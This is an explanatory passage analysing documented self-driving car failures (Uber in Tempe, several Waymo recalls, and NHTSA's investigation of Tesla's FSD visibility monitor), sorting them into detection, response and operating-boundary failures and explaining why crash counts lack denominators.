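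### Tempe, 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published the car's data, timed to fractions of a second. Uber allowed testing in the area at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), in any lighting, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The night was dry, the street was lit, and the car was travelling at just under 45 mph on a route that Uber had mapped, so it was inside its ODD. The software enforced only the restriction to mapped routes, and the person in the driver's seat was responsible for keeping the car within the other limits.

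The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. This is how it labelled the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
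| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane, and it never predicted that she would keep crossing.

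Uber's software already had an output for unknown objects and used it several times, but this made the prediction worse because the software treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Rejecting the known labels is useful only if the system then treats the object with more caution, and Uber's software treated it with less.

Pedestrians and bicyclists were both known classes, but the woman was walking beside a bicycle, an unusual arrangement, in a place where the software didn't expect people. It could not predict that a pedestrian would cross a road away from a crosswalk. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

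The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second if avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which also limit runtime monitors. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin slowing the car gradually, as it did here 0.2 seconds before impact.

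The limit on how quickly braking could increase also mattered, because at 5 m/s² per second the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which cuts this to 0.35 seconds.

Uber relied on the operator as the fallback. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, particularly when failures are rare. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Simulations by Volvo suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

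After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing mid-block. It also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision, and left Volvo's system on. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 version of the software, it recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This shows that the changes addressed this crash, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations, because the engineers knew what they were fixing. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it narrowed the ODD to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

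Uber's earlier records list 37 crashes and incidents during automated driving. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two of them, and in one of those it hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck out into its lane, again a familiar object in an unfamiliar position.

### A pickup towed backwards

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Its failures appear mostly in recall reports, which manufacturers write and NHTSA publishes. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it usually carries out a recall by installing new software or setting new limits on where the cars may drive, and some reports describe a repair Waymo had already made.

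On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move, and doesn't suggest that the cars failed to detect the pickup or mislabelled it. The pickup was a known type of object in an unusual position relative to the tow truck, so this was another unusual arrangement. A detector that scored each object separately might well have found nothing odd. An ODD wouldn't normally help either, because it leaves out how other road users behave.

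Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, and it probably was, but two of its cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other because they ran the same software. An error that occurs in one situation in a million can still affect every car in a fleet that encounters that situation. A warning from the first car to the others might have prevented the second collision.

Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

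### Gates and chains

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes Waymo's recall of software on 1,212 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers across the road. NHTSA had cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more, the last in December 2024; none caused an injury.

It is unclear whether these objects belonged to an unknown class, because Waymo doesn't state whether its training labels included gates or chains. It attributes the collisions either to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the car's response, but doesn't say how many of the 16 had each cause. Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness through its own safety process before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024.

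Gates and chains are difficult for a vehicle to handle even when its classifier has a class for each. Lidar beams can miss most of a chain, as with the plank in the earlier example. A gate is easier to detect, but it blocks the road only when it is closed.

Waymo finished the software update in December 2024 and reported that it had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figures. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, when some, but perhaps not all, of the fleet had the update. Waymo doesn't state which version that car was running.

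### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, its cars might slow for such water but not stop.

The car had the information it needed, but the software responded to it wrongly, so better detection would not have changed the outcome. The system's operating limits also contributed, because they allowed the car to drive on a fast road at a time and place where flooding was likely.

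On the same day, as a first step, Waymo modified its "approved scope of operation", which works much like an ODD, to exclude further conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA recorded that the final remedy was still in development and required an amended report describing it.

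Basing the boundary on weather forecasts and maps made it easier to check. A company can compare the two before the car sets off, whereas the car originally had to judge within seconds whether it could drive through a sheet of water. However, the weather-based rules also keep cars off many roads that turn out to be dry, and they can miss floods that weather didn't cause, such as one from a burst water main.

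In May, after the new limits took effect, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS doesn't give the speed limits on those streets. If some were slower roads that the April change wasn't meant to cover, Waymo had based the new limits too narrowly on the incident that prompted them. If they were fast roads, the new controls had failed to keep the cars away.

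### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Five months later its cars began driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo gives the spring's events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the autumn counts from the documents for a later recall:

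| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins returning to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
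| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

In the Bay Area entries, the cars drove between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a failure to detect, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which is a failure to respond, or both. Waymo reported that the cars in Phoenix had not recognised the closure signs.

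Cones and signs are familiar objects, so a detector of unknown classes could correctly accept every one of them. A row of cones means "closed" because of how workers have arranged it, so the car also has to interpret the arrangement. An ODD could exclude active construction zones, but that clause would have the same weakness as one that excludes debris.

The June software was meant to improve recognition, give construction zones a higher priority, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that cars returned first to Phoenix freeways, with the other cities to follow. Waymo added Austin in September.

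The October and November incidents show that this remedy was insufficient, but not whether it helped. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts aren't directly comparable because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, its service had grown by the autumn, and the two recalls don't define the incidents identically. A comparison would need the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, which Waymo hasn't published.

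The 13 entries in spring also fell on only three dates, with five on one day and seven on another. As with the towed pickup, one closure can cause the same error in many cars that run the same software. Seven entries on the same day are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread problem than entries at seven separate closures would be, although they put more people at risk at once.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two of the November incidents. In one, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates them to 5 and 6 November. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions.

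According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV imposed its restriction by amending Waymo's deployment permit. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The DMV had in effect redrawn the operating boundary, and the new one is simple to observe because a car can identify a freeway from its map far more reliably than it can detect a closed lane. The restriction rules out many harmless trips to prevent a few dangerous ones, which is reasonable while nobody can say how well the cars recognise closures.

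The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This could take a lot of driving, because a tester needs to see a car handle about 3,000 independent closures without a mistake to be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. A hundred cars passing the same cones on the same night would count for much less than a hundred separate closures.

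The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo has stopped freeway trips as an interim remedy. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

### Stopping, then driving on

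On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo doesn't explain how the software made its decision, but the case seems to resemble Tempe in that the system had the right information and stopped using it when the sensor's view changed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

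A similar problem occurred with school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The cars' detection had worked at least well enough to start the right response.

The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 occasions when Waymo cars passed stopped buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. At least five came after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

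The bus and freeway cases are reasons for caution about any recall remedied by a software update, because an update can correct the recorded cases and still fail on slightly different ones. Performance on the road after the update is the only convincing test, and Waymo's recall reports on the towed pickup and the gates contain no such follow-up.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system despite its name, so the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when needed. Since mid-2021, Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. When it began the change, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had become too poor. This software is a runtime monitor in everyday use, on a far larger scale than the prototypes built for aircraft.

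NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or dust. In March 2026, it moved to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA was examining six more crashes that might be related, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

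By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the monitor did not detect in some crashes that glare or something in the air had degraded the camera's view, and in others it gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

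In those further crashes, the monitor and the driving software may have missed the same things because both depend on the same cameras. NHTSA has not established that this caused the failures. It has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it might have prevented them. The estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six.

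NHTSA selected these nine cases because they ended in a crash, so three out of nine is not the monitor's success rate. The count leaves out occasions when the monitor warned a driver in time, as well as warnings on clear roads. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, a result of three in nine would be compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 70%.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers the monitor's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms. It also includes the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust, and the conditions the system can't recognise at all.

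NHTSA asks in some of its questions how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. These delays matter because a monitor that is always right could still be useless if it took five seconds.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any tests of how the change affected drivers. It separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. A quieter alert may bother drivers less on clear roads, but a Level 2 system depends on the driver noticing the alert.

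The system's limits are also in dispute. NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to someone who had written that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe this have less reason to watch for conditions the system can't handle. NHTSA asks whether this and similar statements match what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests.

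Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA had apparently announced neither a recall nor any other outcome by early December.

### Detection, response and boundary

Most of these cases belong under more than one heading:

| Case | Failure to detect | Failure to respond | Failure to define the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Never labelled the woman a pedestrian | Treated unknown objects as stationary and delayed braking | Allowed roads where people cross mid-block, which the software didn't expect |
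| Towed pickup | None reported | Predicted its movement wrongly | None reported |
| Gates and chains | In some collisions | In some collisions | None reported |
| Flooded road | None | Slowed but didn't stop | Allowed fast roads with a raised risk of flooding |
| Construction zones, April and May | Missed closures | Gave other hazards too much priority | Allowed freeways although cars didn't reliably recognise closures |
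| School buses | None reported | Drove on too early | None reported |
| Tesla's monitor | Missed glare and dust | Warned too late | Stated limits under investigation |

The table's entries depend partly on judgement. Predicting how the pickup would move comes between detecting it and steering round it, and the table counts it as part of the response. The boundary column is also open to argument, because almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on a boundary that was too wide.

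Sorting the failures still matters because each needs a different repair. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs might have helped Tesla's monitor, and possibly the cars that missed closures, but it would not have helped the car that had already detected the flood. In the Tempe case, it would have replaced "vehicle" more often with "other", a label the software handled badly.

None of the three object cases clearly involved an unknown class. Two involved known types of object in unusual arrangements, and it is unclear whether the gates and chains belonged to known classes. None of the cases is clearly comparable to the fallen sofa, perhaps because such objects are rare on the road, because lidar and similar checks usually catch them, or because the reports contain too little detail. Waymo left the cause field empty or entered "not reported" in all four of its recall reports on the pickup,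 the gates, the flood and the spring construction zones. It didn't state in any of them whether its cars score objects for unfamiliarity.

### Waymo's crash record and the missing denominators

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall safety record is good by its own account. In December 2025, BGR reported Waymo's figures as 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have in comparable driving, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Scripps News later reported that the company's data showed 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

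These figures come from the company and depend on how it chose the human drivers for comparison. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers some outside support, finding that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025, because Waymo put more cars on the road.

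The crash record is consistent with the recalls. Waymo's cars can have few serious crashes and still enter closed lanes, because an entry without a collision isn't counted as a crash. Luck, or workers getting out of the way, may have helped prevent collisions. A handful of entries isn't enough to show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also drive into construction zones.

A vehicle's crash rate depends on many things besides its classifier, including cautious speeds, good braking and the reactions of other drivers. It can therefore be low even if the classifier is poor at recognising unfamiliar objects, as long as such objects are rare or the rest of the system compensates. The crash rate is the right measure of whether a robotaxi is safer than a taxi, but it doesn't measure how often the car recognises that it has met something outside its training.

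For that, one would need to know how many unfamiliar situations the cars met and handled well. The closed lanes show how much depends on this number. Waymo carries over half a million passengers' trips a week, which makes about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days when the 11 autumn incidents occurred. Suppose, since the real figure isn't public, that some small share of those trips reached a closed freeway lane:

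| Trips that reach a closed lane | Encounters in 40 days | Share mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | About 2,900 | 0.4% |
| One in 10,000 | About 290 | 4% |
| One in 100,000 | About 29 | 38% |

The 11 incidents could have come from a car that recognises almost all closures or from one that misses more than a third of them.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. Cases usually reach the official record after a crash, a complaint or a widely shared video. NHTSA noted that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and it believes that some may have gone unreported. Outsiders can check little of this. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the investigation's public page listed 55 documents, nearly all of them fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

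Counts from outside the official record have the opposite problem. Scripps News reports that CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of its rides are uneventful. Both claims can be true of a service this large, but neither establishes how many difficult situations occurred.

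These sources record almost no successes. If a robotaxi recognises that a fallen wardrobe is in its lane and steers round it, nobody has to file a report. The company probably has the recording, so it could count such encounters and publish the total alongside its crashes. Until companies do that, the official record can show how these systems fail but not their miss rate, which benchmark tests don't establish either.
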